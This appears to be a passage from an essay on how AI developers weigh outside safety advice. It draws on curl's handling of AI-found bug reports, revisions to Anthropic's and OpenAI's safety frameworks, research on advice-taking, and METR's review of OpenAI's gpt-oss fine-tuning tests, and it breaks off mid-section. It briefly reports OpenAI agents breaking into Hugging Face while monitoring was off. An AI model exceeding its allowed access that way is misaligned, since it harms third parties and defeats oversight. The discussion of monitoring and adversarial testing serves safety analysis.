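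The sender is short of people too. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company was limited by how many findings people could validate. Anthropic therefore lets projects either wait for checked reports or sign up to get everything at once. Its *OSS Scanner* recommends the second option only to projects that already keep up with the serious reports they receive. This approach is considerate because the people who will sort the reports decide how much they want to receive.

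curl's maintainers have had both kinds of result from the same sender. By early November Anthropic had sent them 45 reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had published 34 of these, rejecting 19 as vulnerabilities, confirming six as minor and leaving nine undecided. Tong had used the same scanning service to find the severe flaw in September. If Anthropic had kept quiet, curl's maintainers would have saved many hours on the 19, and might not have learned about the severe one until somebody used it.

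### What sorting costs

Software flaws are unusually easy to judge because the team can run the code. Proposals for safeguards are often more open-ended, so the Deepwater Horizon disaster is a closer comparison. In 2010 a BP oil well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the public sent in 123,000 ideas for capping it or cleaning up the oil. The US ocean agency NOAA reports that 470 made the initial cut, 100 received a formal evaluation and responders used about 30, or roughly one in 4,100. Cortez's *BP Alternative Response Technologies Progressing Learnings* gives a higher figure of at least 45 recommended for use, which is still a tiny share. Many of the other ideas were good but late. Federal News Network relayed a BP manager's account that hundreds if not thousands of outsiders proposed something similar to the cap that stopped the flow, which the company's engineers had already thought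 of.

The claim that outsiders lack context is broadly right. Whether reading their advice slows the project down depends on how many proposals there are, who reads them and how quickly a reader can reject a bad one.

As an invented example, suppose a developer receives 400 proposals in a year. Each takes half an hour to screen, 20 of them merit ten hours of study each, and the developer adopts 5. Screening takes 200 hours and study another 200, so the developer spends 80 hours on review per adopted safeguard. In general, if *N* proposals take *s* hours each to screen, *G* of them take *d* hours each to study, and the developer adopts *A*, it spends (*Ns* + *Gd*)/*A* hours on review per adopted safeguard.

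Now suppose people start writing proposals with AI and the total rises to 4,000, with the same 20 good ones among them. Screening takes 2,000 hours, study still takes 200, and each adopted safeguard costs 440 hours. The developer can bring this down in several ways:

| Arrangement | Screening hours | Study hours | Adopted | Hours per adopted safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 proposals, half an hour each | 200 | 200 | 5 | 80 |
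| 4,000 proposals, half an hour each | 2,000 | 200 | 5 | 440 |
| 4,000 on a fixed form, six minutes each | 400 | 200 | 5 | 120 |
| 4,000 through an automatic filter that passes 400 | 200 | 160 | 4 | 90 |
| 4,000 through an intermediary that passes 40 | 20 | 200 | 5 | 44 |

A fixed form helps because the reader knows where to look, but it has to ask for something hard to fake. Curl's maintainers learned this when reporters stopped ticking the box about AI use. Their system for contributed code works better because about 200 automatic checks run on each contribution, and nobody needs to look at it until it passes.

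The automatic filter in the example wrongly discards four of the 20 good proposals, including one the developer would have adopted. It takes only 90 hours per safeguard, but whether that saving is worthwhile depends on what the lost safeguard would have prevented. The intermediary, perhaps a university group or a nonprofit evaluator, seems to save the most time for the developer, who reads only 40 proposals. But somebody outside the company will need to be paid for the other 2,000 hours of screening, and the developer has to trust their judgement about what to leave out.

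BP filtered the ideas in two stages. A Businessweek report quoted in *Your insights wanted at the save the gulf site* described 70 workers who scrutinised the ideas first and 43 engineers, from BP and government agencies, who reviewed the most promising. Most of the 123,000 ideas therefore never reached an engineer.

In the worst case in the table, the developer spends 2,200 hours a year, or slightly more than one full-time employee's time. That would overwhelm curl's small team, but a company trying to raise $30 billion can afford it, and could have one of its own AI models do the first sort. It would be harder to quickly hire more of the few specialists who can judge a serious proposal. But in this example, the bad proposals add nothing to the specialists' 200 hours, provided that somebody else does the screening. The developer should also compare the 440 hours, or eleven weeks of one person's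 time, with what a safeguard is worth. That much time is easy to justify for a test that stops a model from attacking strangers' computers, but not for a slightly clearer warning label.

The disruption argument is still right about the people who sent the extra 3,600 proposals. Each of them took half an hour of somebody's time and contributed nothing, so it would have been better if they had kept quiet. But people with bad proposals usually believe they have good ones, and telling everybody to keep quiet will mostly deter the conscientious. It would be more useful to give people a way to check whether a proposal is good before they send it.

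### When delay is the point

So far "disruption" has meant time spent on proposals that produce nothing useful, but it can also mean the time a good safeguard takes. If an outsider persuades a developer to spend another month testing a model, the release is a month late. That month isn't wasted, because the developer decided the test was worth the delay.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developer regrets the time it spent, knowing the result. curl's maintainers surely regret the hours they spent on invented flaws, but probably not the 22 repairs in the October release, even though those took time from new features they would have enjoyed writing more.

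Some correct advice also disrupts the work. Stenberg complains of AI-generated reports that curl misbehaves under a bizarre sequence of settings no real user would ever choose. His team can't simply ignore these reports, because another body may then add the flaw to the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An outsider can similarly distract an AI developer by raising a real risk that is too small to matter.

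### Less careful rivals

The worry that rivals will get ahead depends on advice delaying the project. If a separate member of staff screens the proposals, the engineers can keep training the model. The worry is more serious for safeguards that themselves delay the work, such as a pause, because a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a worse one.

A developer that worries a delay would help less careful rivals is free to refuse a particular proposal, but that worry isn't a reason for outsiders not to make it. They can send the same proposal to every developer at once and say that it is meant for all of them, so that each would face a similar delay if they all agreed. The claim that rivals are less careful is also suspect, because every company can make it and they can't all be right. If that claim justified ignoring outsiders, it would also justify ignoring the company's own safety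 staff, whose recommendations can delay a release just as much.

### Refusing without giving away secrets

A developer can refuse a suggestion without explaining why, so outsiders who only make suggestions don't force it to reveal anything. BP used a form letter, which a recipient published in *BP's Form Response to Offer of Help*. The letter said his idea was "Already Considered/Planned, Not Feasible, or Not Possible", without saying which. This took BP almost no effort and revealed almost nothing. But someone whose idea BP was already using got the same answer as someone whose idea was hopeless, so neither learned how to make a better suggestion.

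Ticking one of three boxes would be more helpful and just as quick. However, a rival could then submit proposals to learn which methods a developer already uses. A developer worried about this could give vague answers only on sensitive subjects. Similarly, curl's maintainers have handled minor flaws in public since 26 October 2026 and kept only serious ones private. They could quickly tell that over 90% of recent submissions were below the serious level. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws, but hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check repairs.

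Publishing the reasons for a decision can also save time. One reporter disputed curl's decision that a bug was not a vulnerability and took the case to MITRE, the organisation that settled the dispute. MITRE contacted the team about its reasoning in February, May and June 2026. Each time, Stenberg sent much the same answer with a link to the original public discussion, and MITRE eventually agreed with him. The repetition annoyed him, but he didn't have to reconstruct the decision from memory.

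When a developer's reasons for refusing a safeguard really must stay secret, the method used in Anthropic's ledger offers a partial solution. Before Anthropic can safely describe a flaw, it publishes a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can work out the description from the code, but changing even one word of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can check that it is the original. A developer could publish a hash of its reasons in the same way, then show the reasons to a court or an inquiry years later. The hash would prove that the company had written those reasons down at the time, rather than inventing them after an accident, but it would not prove that the reasons were good.

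### What makes a proposal cheap to consider

Stenberg has published a guide for people who report flaws, and most of it also applies to proposing safeguards. He wants a report to begin with a few sentences in which a human explains the problem and the harm it does. If the reporter can't write them, he says, the reporter doesn't yet understand the flaw and should work it out first. Trying to write these sentences gives people the private test they need before they send anything.

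A proposal should be specific enough that the reader can tell whether the company already does it. A developer can answer yes or no within a minute to "require two people to approve any copy of the model's weights", but not to "take security more seriously". The proposer should also check what the developer has published, starting with its safety framework, to avoid wasting the team's time. In May 2026 an AI-written analysis of curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's security team spent hours on them and found one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three behaviours that curl's documentation already described.

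A proposal should go to someone who can act on it, through the channel that person uses. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* refuses reports by email because the team loses track of them. At an AI company, a proposal for delay needs to reach senior managers as well as the safety group. Stenberg also asks people with several findings to check first whether the team would prefer to receive them in a single list or gradually.

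The proposer should estimate the staff time, delay and lost sales that a safeguard would involve. Outsiders will often get this wrong, but a developer can correct a wrong estimate faster than it can produce one from scratch. Doing part of the work helps even more. Stenberg likes reporters to include a repair, even an imperfect one, and someone proposing a new safety test could likewise send a draft. The estimate of the danger has to be honest too. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Anthropic's model rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, against 51.3% for the maintainers. If nearly everything is marked urgent, a busy reader can't use the label to decide what to open first. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project checks each finding and attaches a proof before reporting it, and he says maintainers have fixed the problems in 80% of its 120 reports.

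Finally, a proposal should be testable. For a software flaw, this means including a small program that triggers it. Stenberg points out that if the reporter leaves this out, the team has to write it. Tong's report in September came with a ready-made environment in which curl's maintainers could watch the flaw happen, which probably helped them confirm it so quickly. Some AI safeguards can be tested just as directly, for example with a set of requests that get past a model's defences now and should fail after the repair. For safeguards that can't, such as stronger oversight by the board, the proposer can suggest a trial on one release and say in advance what result would show that the safeguard wasn't worth keeping.

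## Whether developers and outsiders have reason to trust each other

An outsider who suggests a safeguard trusts the developer to decide well, while a developer that acts on the suggestion trusts the outsider to know the subject and have no hidden purpose. These two kinds of trust depend on different evidence, and one can be justified when the other isn't.

### Would the team be sane enough?

Wei Dai (2012) raised doubts about developers in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. The forum called a safe AGI "Friendly AI", and the team belonged to a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Some people thought MIRI's project would increase the danger. Its defenders replied that it was too early to tell, so the institute should first investigate whether a safe design was feasible.

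Dai found that reasonable, except that the investigators would be judging their own project. They might overestimate their abilities and therefore the safety of their design. After developing a lot of theory, they might carry on because of the effort already spent (the sunk cost fallacy). They might also become attached to their status and identity as Friendly AI researchers. If most of the team decided to give up, those who disagreed might leave and start their own AGI projects, taking dangerous knowledge with them. This could happen even in a team with good judgement on average, because the least cautious members would be the ones who continued.

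Commenters suggested organising the work so that it depended less on anyone's character. One suggested giving the feasibility question to a separate team that would not go on to build the system. Dai suspected the money could be better spent, but the commenter pointed out that worried donors might pay for a separate team when they wouldn't pay for a better main one. Another reply described a NASA software group whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its programmers. A third proposed two groups, one trying to prove a design feasible and the other trying to disprove it, perhaps swapping roles partway. Dai's own model was cryptography, where dozens of teams submit competing designs and attack each other's.

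Publishers use two proofreaders to estimate how many errors both have missed. If the readers work independently, the usual estimate is the number only the first found, times the number only the second found, divided by the number both found. Suppose one reader finds 8 errors that the other missed, the other finds 6 that the first missed, and both find 12. About 8 × 6 / 12 = 4 errors probably remain. But if both readers tend to overlook the same kinds of error, their findings will overlap more than independent readers' would, and the estimate will be too low. Colleagues with similar training and the same stake in the project probably overlook similar things. An outsider can therefore be useful even if he is a worse proofreader overall, because he overlooks different errors.

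Dai liked several of these ideas but thought they made the outlook worse. All of them meant "doubling the required resources or multiplying them several times", which would slow a careful team relative to people who didn't care about safety.

Dai returned to the subject in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013). Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute, had argued that one purpose of a small team was to have people who could abandon a design they couldn't show to be safe. Dai doubted that they would know when to stop, because a design would rest on philosophical assumptions and philosophers have almost never settled a significant problem to general satisfaction. He feared the team would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, replied that the philosophers who had failed seemed to him "entirely different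 sorts of creatures", so he didn't see their record as much evidence about his own chances. Another commenter questioned whether a safe system required anyone to solve such problems, since developers might build one that leaves people in control and able to correct it.

That last objection is a good one, and today's developers mostly hope for something similar. But Yudkowsky's reply shows why outsiders have trouble assessing a team's confidence. Almost any team can explain how it differs from the people who failed before, and occasionally the team is right.

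Dai's worry about cost applies less today, because he was writing about a nonprofit with very little money, and the companies now building AGI can afford a second team. Outsiders also do some of the duplicate work at their own expense. They see less than an internal team would, but their careers don't depend on the project's success.

His worry about overconfidence now has a real example. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while nobody was running the monitoring system on the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system adds about 20% to the computing used, which is expensive but far less than doubling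 it.

### What companies promised and what they changed

Outsiders can check whether a company kept its promises, though they can't directly examine its team's sanity. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies substantially revised these safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

| Revision | Earlier position | Later position | Company's reason |
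|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, persuasion | Tracked AI persuasion as a risk, up to a "Critical" level | Dropped persuasion from the framework | It does not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI, April 2025, rivals | Made no exception for what rivals do | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Such a release could change the overall risk |
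| Anthropic, May 2025, theft by insiders | Its ASL-3 security standard explicitly left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | The standard leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Misuse by the public was a likelier danger than theft by the few employees capable of it |
| Anthropic, February 2026, pausing | Would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Promises a shorter list of its own measures and recommends the rest to the whole industry | A company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace |
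| Anthropic, February 2026, theft by states | Required protection against state-level thieves at a higher capability level | Recommends this protection to the industry | One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone |

The pause is the most disputed of these changes. Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. But the promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund (2026) trace through the policy's earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could lower its safeguards if any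 competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think many people still thought the pause was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

*Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) gives several reasons for rewriting the policy. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade others to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a RAND study had concluded that the highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible. Semafor's *Anthropic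 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's remark that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic already had competitors in September 2023, so competition alone can't explain why the promise made sense then and not in 2026. The company's account suggests it expected governments to be helping by the time the promise became hard to keep. That was a reasonable hope, but people who relied on the promise weren't told that it depended on a political forecast.

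Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to accept it partly. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the retreat without copying the new reports that came with it. They also object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress. But Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards, and they had doubted that it would ever really pause. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

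That is probably right as advice to Anthropic, but it isn't much comfort to an outsider deciding how far to rely on the next promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong safety argument, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also applies, in a different form, if all the relevant competitors have strong safeguards. So the promise is weakest in a close race against a careless rival, when outsiders would most want it. For other cases, Anthropic writes only that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

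In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause covers release rather than training, so it is narrower than the old promise, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Still, it shows that the company was willing to stop releases for safety even without the pledge.

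OpenAI's record is mixed as well. The watchdog site AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version clearly better organised and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave while the company is using them internally. But it said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that they worked. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership makes the final decision. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced by the reason for dropping persuasion from the framework. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought OpenAI still had to deal with its part. The old framework's Critical level covered a model that could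 persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which would be more than a minor harm.

The framework had some effect even when it became inconvenient. In August 2026 OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold after finding that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, and accepted that it required stronger safeguards. A company that only wanted to look safe could have argued that the evidence was ambiguous. But OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building. According to Constantin in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for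 such assessments in July, which the company disputes.

Judging by this record, an outsider can expect these two companies to take some burdensome precautions and to announce changes to their policies. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online with the alterations marked, which let critics compare them. An outsider has much less reason to expect the companies to keep any particular promise once it becomes a burden. Leaving a developer to decide about an additional test or a staffing rule seems sensible, because a mistake there is usually reversible. When a decision could cause a catastrophe, an outsider should not rely only on a safety framework that the company can rewrite, and should look for evidence of a check by someone outside the company.

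### Why a developer might distrust outsiders

Developers have their own reasons to distrust outsiders. A proposal might come from someone who works for a rival or hopes to, and a safeguard that is easy for the rival to adopt may be hard for everyone else. An adviser who needs to see confidential work could leak it, deliberately or not. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, now examines both Anthropic and OpenAI from the inside, so it holds secrets that each company would like to know about the other. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for its outside assessors that include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

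The less outsiders depend on a company, the harder it is for the company to restrain them. Anthropic nevertheless asks for independence in its policy on reviewers. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. Individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic. These rules are meant to stop reviewers from being too lenient, and they would do little about an adviser who was too hostile.

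The usual worry about campaigners is that they are hostile. Someone who thinks nobody should build AGI has a reason to like any safeguard that takes a long time, whether or not it works. A developer can test for this by asking what result would satisfy the proposer. If someone asks for a three-month security review and can describe one that the company would pass, the proposal is probably about security. If no result would satisfy them, they are asking the company to stop. That may be the right request, but the proposer should have made it openly, and the developer should consider it as a proposal to stop.

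A campaigner's motive also matters less when the developer can check the argument. If someone hostile to the company sends in a test, an engineer can run it and see whether the model fails. Motives matter more for claims that nobody at the company can check, such as a biologist's opinion that a model's answers would help someone make a weapon.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, when the novice can't assess their technical claims. He found five kinds of evidence to use:

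- the arguments the experts give for their own view and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what qualified judges think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their past record

Goldman noted that a novice usually can't follow the technical steps of an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is only indirect evidence of expertise, since some people are simply better at debating. The number of people who agree can mislead too. If a guru's followers would repeat whatever he said, true or false, a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Fifty signatures on an open letter therefore count for more if the signatories reached their views separately.

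Goldman thought past records might be a novice's best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A novice seems unable to tell whether an expert's past claims were correct, but Goldman answered that some claims become easy to check later. Only an astronomer can predict the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens on that date.

An outsider whom a developer doesn't know can start with modest claims that the company can check within weeks, for instance that a particular attack will get past a model's defences. If he is right several times, the company has a reason to listen when he raises something it can't check. That reason is imperfect, because being good at finding flaws in software doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophes. Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting an AI catastrophe, because none has happened yet, and that includes the company's own experts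 who say the risk is small.

The developer can also be the novice in these exchanges. A chief executive who hears one thing from the company's safety team and another from an outside specialist in infectious disease may be as much a novice as the one Goldman describes. A company that dismisses outsiders for lack of expertise has to specify which expertise they lack, since people who know how to train a model don't necessarily know how an epidemic spreads or how burglars choose a building.

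### How much weight people give to advice

Even a developer that has good reason to trust an adviser may not give the advice its due. Psychologists measure this with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer puts the risk of some failure at 2%, an adviser says 10%, and the engineer moves to 4%. The weight she gave the advice is (4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.25, where 0 means she ignored it and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure depends on the scale, which matters for small risks. The engineer doubled her estimate, and the adviser's was five times her original, so on a logarithmic scale the weight is log 2 / log 5 = 0.43.

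In *Advice taking in decision making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, showed them somebody else's estimate, and let them revise. On average, people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice. They called this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the adviser's conclusion. Participants also learned quickly which advisers were good, but their opinions of them fell more easily than they rose. An outsider who exaggerates one danger may therefore need to give several accurate warnings to regain the team's trust.

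Later work supports the general finding. Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined more than a hundred data sets and found an average weight of about 0.39. But such averages combine very different responses. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in *Strategies for revising judgment* (2009) that people often keep their first answer completely, and at other times go halfway or switch to the adviser's answer. A company's choice about a proposed safeguard is closer to this pattern, since it usually can't adopt only part of an extra test.

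Giving advice a low weight can be correct. If two people's errors are independent and equally large on average, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is twice as large as the engineer's, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2, because it depends on the squares of the errors. An engineer who gives a weight of 0.25 to an outsider with much poorer information may even be giving slightly too much. But the experiments show that people also discount advisers who know as much as they do.

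Power seems to make the problem worse. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports four studies. In one, working professionals rated their own power and their co-workers rated how well they took advice. In others, the researchers gave participants more or less power before an estimation task. More powerful people took less advice in all four studies, apparently because they were more confident, and in the last study their final answers were also less accurate.

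Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012) found in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* that people who felt less powerful gave more weight to experts than to novices, while people who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The powerful participants were also more confident and felt they were competing with the adviser. When the researchers led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, those participants favoured the experts. If this holds for executives, they are more likely to listen to an outsider who begins by offering to help solve a problem than to one who begins by announcing that the company has failed to solve it.

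Applying these findings to an AI company requires care. Feeling powerful for a few minutes in an experiment is not much like running a company for ten years, although the survey of professionals is closer. Questions about the dates of historical events have correct answers, and nobody loses money by revising a guess. Most importantly, the participants were individuals, while company decisions involve several people.

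Groups may be worse listeners than individuals. Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller, in *The cost of collaboration* (2012), found that people working in pairs gave less weight to outside estimates than people working alone, because having a partner made them more confident. Passing advice up a hierarchy could weaken it further. With the same estimates of 2% for the company and 10% for the outsider, an outsider who persuades the safety group to move 30% of the way brings it to 4.4%. If the group reports this figure to an executive who also started at 2%, and the executive moves 30% of the way towards it, the executive ends at 2.72%. The outsider's advice has then had a weight of only 0.09, and a company that had decided to act at 3% would not act.

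This is only arithmetic, and a real executive might accept the safety group's number. A company can also protect itself in ways an individual rarely does, by writing down its estimate before it hears the advice, giving the executive the outsider's own reasons instead of a summary, and writing down the new estimate afterwards. Comparing the two estimates would show how much weight the company gives to advice, which I suspect few companies know.

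### Private advice and public criticism

People who advise companies privately often say that public attacks make a company defensive and ruin the trust advisers depend on. Public critics answer that a company can politely ignore private advice for years.

The critics have a good recent example. In October 2026, Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaked, and safety advocates objected publicly that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Some were "viscerally angry". The company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The revision may not improve it, and Anthropic might have changed the draft anyway, but the announcement came after the public criticism. OpenAI staff, by contrast, reportedly gave private warnings before the Hugging Face incident, to no effect.

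Amodei also gives the critics some support, perhaps unintentionally. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, companies adopt safeguards partly because of outside scrutiny, which private advice does not create.

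But private advice sometimes works without any public criticism. British and American government testers found problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them. There may be many more cases like this, because a company that takes good advice has little reason to announce it, while public disputes are widely known. Any count of known cases will therefore make public criticism look more effective than it is.

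Criticism doesn't necessarily destroy trust, either. METR publishes its conclusions about Anthropic's risks and still has access to the company. Apollo Research argued publicly that testing finished models is not enough, and OpenAI later made Apollo one of its assessors. Companies may, however, choose critics whose manner they can tolerate, so a harsher critic might not get the same treatment. A breach of confidence would plainly destroy trust, but someone who criticises a published policy uses nothing that the company gave them privately.

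Whether private advice or public criticism works better probably depends on what the outsider wants. A developer is glad to hear privately about a flaw it would want to fix anyway. If the safeguard would mean giving up a launch or a lead over rivals, private advice gives the developer no new reason to adopt it, but public criticism might. Different people can take the two approaches. An adviser with access to confidential work can explain exactly what is wrong, and a critic without access makes it harder for the company to do nothing.

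The arrangement fails if advisers become too attached to their access. Dai worried that researchers would grow attached to being the people who build safe AI, and people can grow just as attached to being consulted by the builders. If an evaluator has spent years gaining access to a company, its reputation and perhaps its budget depend on keeping that access, and it can always find a reason to save its objection for a more important occasion.

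## How invited reviewers make recommendations and what developers do with them

Invited reviewers, who examine a developer's plans or systems at its request, can expect somebody at the company to read their advice, but they accept limits on what they can examine and publish. OpenAI's 2025 review of its gpt-oss models is a useful case because the company and one of the reviewers both published accounts of it, and the accounts don't quite agree.

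### What OpenAI asked the reviewers to do

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker could train away a model's refusals and that OpenAI would have no way to withdraw the model. Before the release, OpenAI staff therefore simulated such an attack by training the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They tested the result and concluded that it did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High".

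That result is only reassuring if the staff tried as hard as a real attacker would, so OpenAI asked outsiders to check its methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company didn't ask them to repeat the experiments because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and expertise. This is a fair reason, but the reviewers still had to judge experiments they could not run.

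OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. It gave them an early draft of its paper on the method, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model that it had trained the same way. The reviewers then had a one-hour meeting to ask questions of the researchers who wrote the paper.

OpenAI also set rules for what reviewers could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to improve the tests or add new ones, concern a catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the rules had also allowed recommendations about safeguards on the model itself. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

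These rules made the reviewers' advice easy to use. They also excluded the proposals most likely to delay the release, such as a laboratory trial lasting several months. A reviewer who thought the whole release was a mistake would have had to say so outside the review.

### METR's seventeen recommendations

METR's 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. Seven were about getting the best possible performance out of the model, six asked for further tests, three requested information, and one, which METR gave a low priority, suggested a safeguard. METR marked six of the 17 as highly urgent.

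| METR's urgent request | OpenAI's response, as METR describes it |
|---|---|
| Check the results of a test called ProtocolQA more thoroughly | Fixed a version that had overstated performance, and reran all the models |
| Train the model on biology data closer to that test | Added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors |
| Show how scores in biology and hacking improve with more computing | Published this for one test |
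| State what money, skill and data a poorly resourced attacker would have | Defined this in the paper |
| Separate questions the model refused from those it couldn't answer | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Justified using the test but did not publish the criteria |

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. METR paid it so much attention because it looked likely to determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline in OpenAI's other three biology tests.

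The last row of the table is the most important, because nobody can check whether a model is below a threshold without knowing what the threshold is. OpenAI told METR that it decided through a "holistic process" that took into account test results, likely attacks and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" (set in advance) for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had recorded them.

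A company may have good reasons to keep such thresholds private. Before the tests begin, it could still show them to reviewers, a compromise METR suggests, or publish a hash of them, as Anthropic does with software flaws it can't yet describe. Either would show that nobody changed the thresholds after seeing the score.

### Counting what OpenAI adopted

OpenAI reports that its reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. It does not break these figures down by reviewer. METR writes that OpenAI credited itself with adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as adopted and METR counts as only partly addressed.

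If the nine is right, subtraction gives the figures for SecureBio and Kang:

| Source of recommendations | Made | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on OpenAI's more generous count | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| SecureBio and Kang, by subtraction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total reported by OpenAI | 22 | 11 | 11 |

The number of urgent recommendations is harder to reconcile. OpenAI counted 12, and METR marked six of its own as urgent. That leaves six for the other reviewers, who seem to have made only five recommendations between them. OpenAI must have combined, divided or labelled at least one item differently from METR. Its list of adopted items also has ten entries instead of 11, perhaps because one entry covers both the criteria and the use of ProtocolQA.

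METR's and OpenAI's accounts differ in ways that a single adoption rate can hide, though none of the discrepancies is large. The two organizations disagree about whether OpenAI adopted the recommendation that mattered most for checking its conclusion. On the third urgent request, OpenAI says it added plots for both biology and hacking, while METR found them for only one test in the published paper but still counted the request as met.

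The urgent label seems to have helped. OpenAI acted on three quarters of the urgent recommendations but only two of the other ten. It may have respected the reviewers' priorities, or the urgent requests may have been easier to accept. Some took only a few paragraphs, such as stating what resources an attacker would have, but OpenAI also did the harder work of adding training data and building a new test.

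### The three refusals with reasons

OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three recommendations, all of which reviewers had marked as urgent. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so these three probably came from other reviewers.

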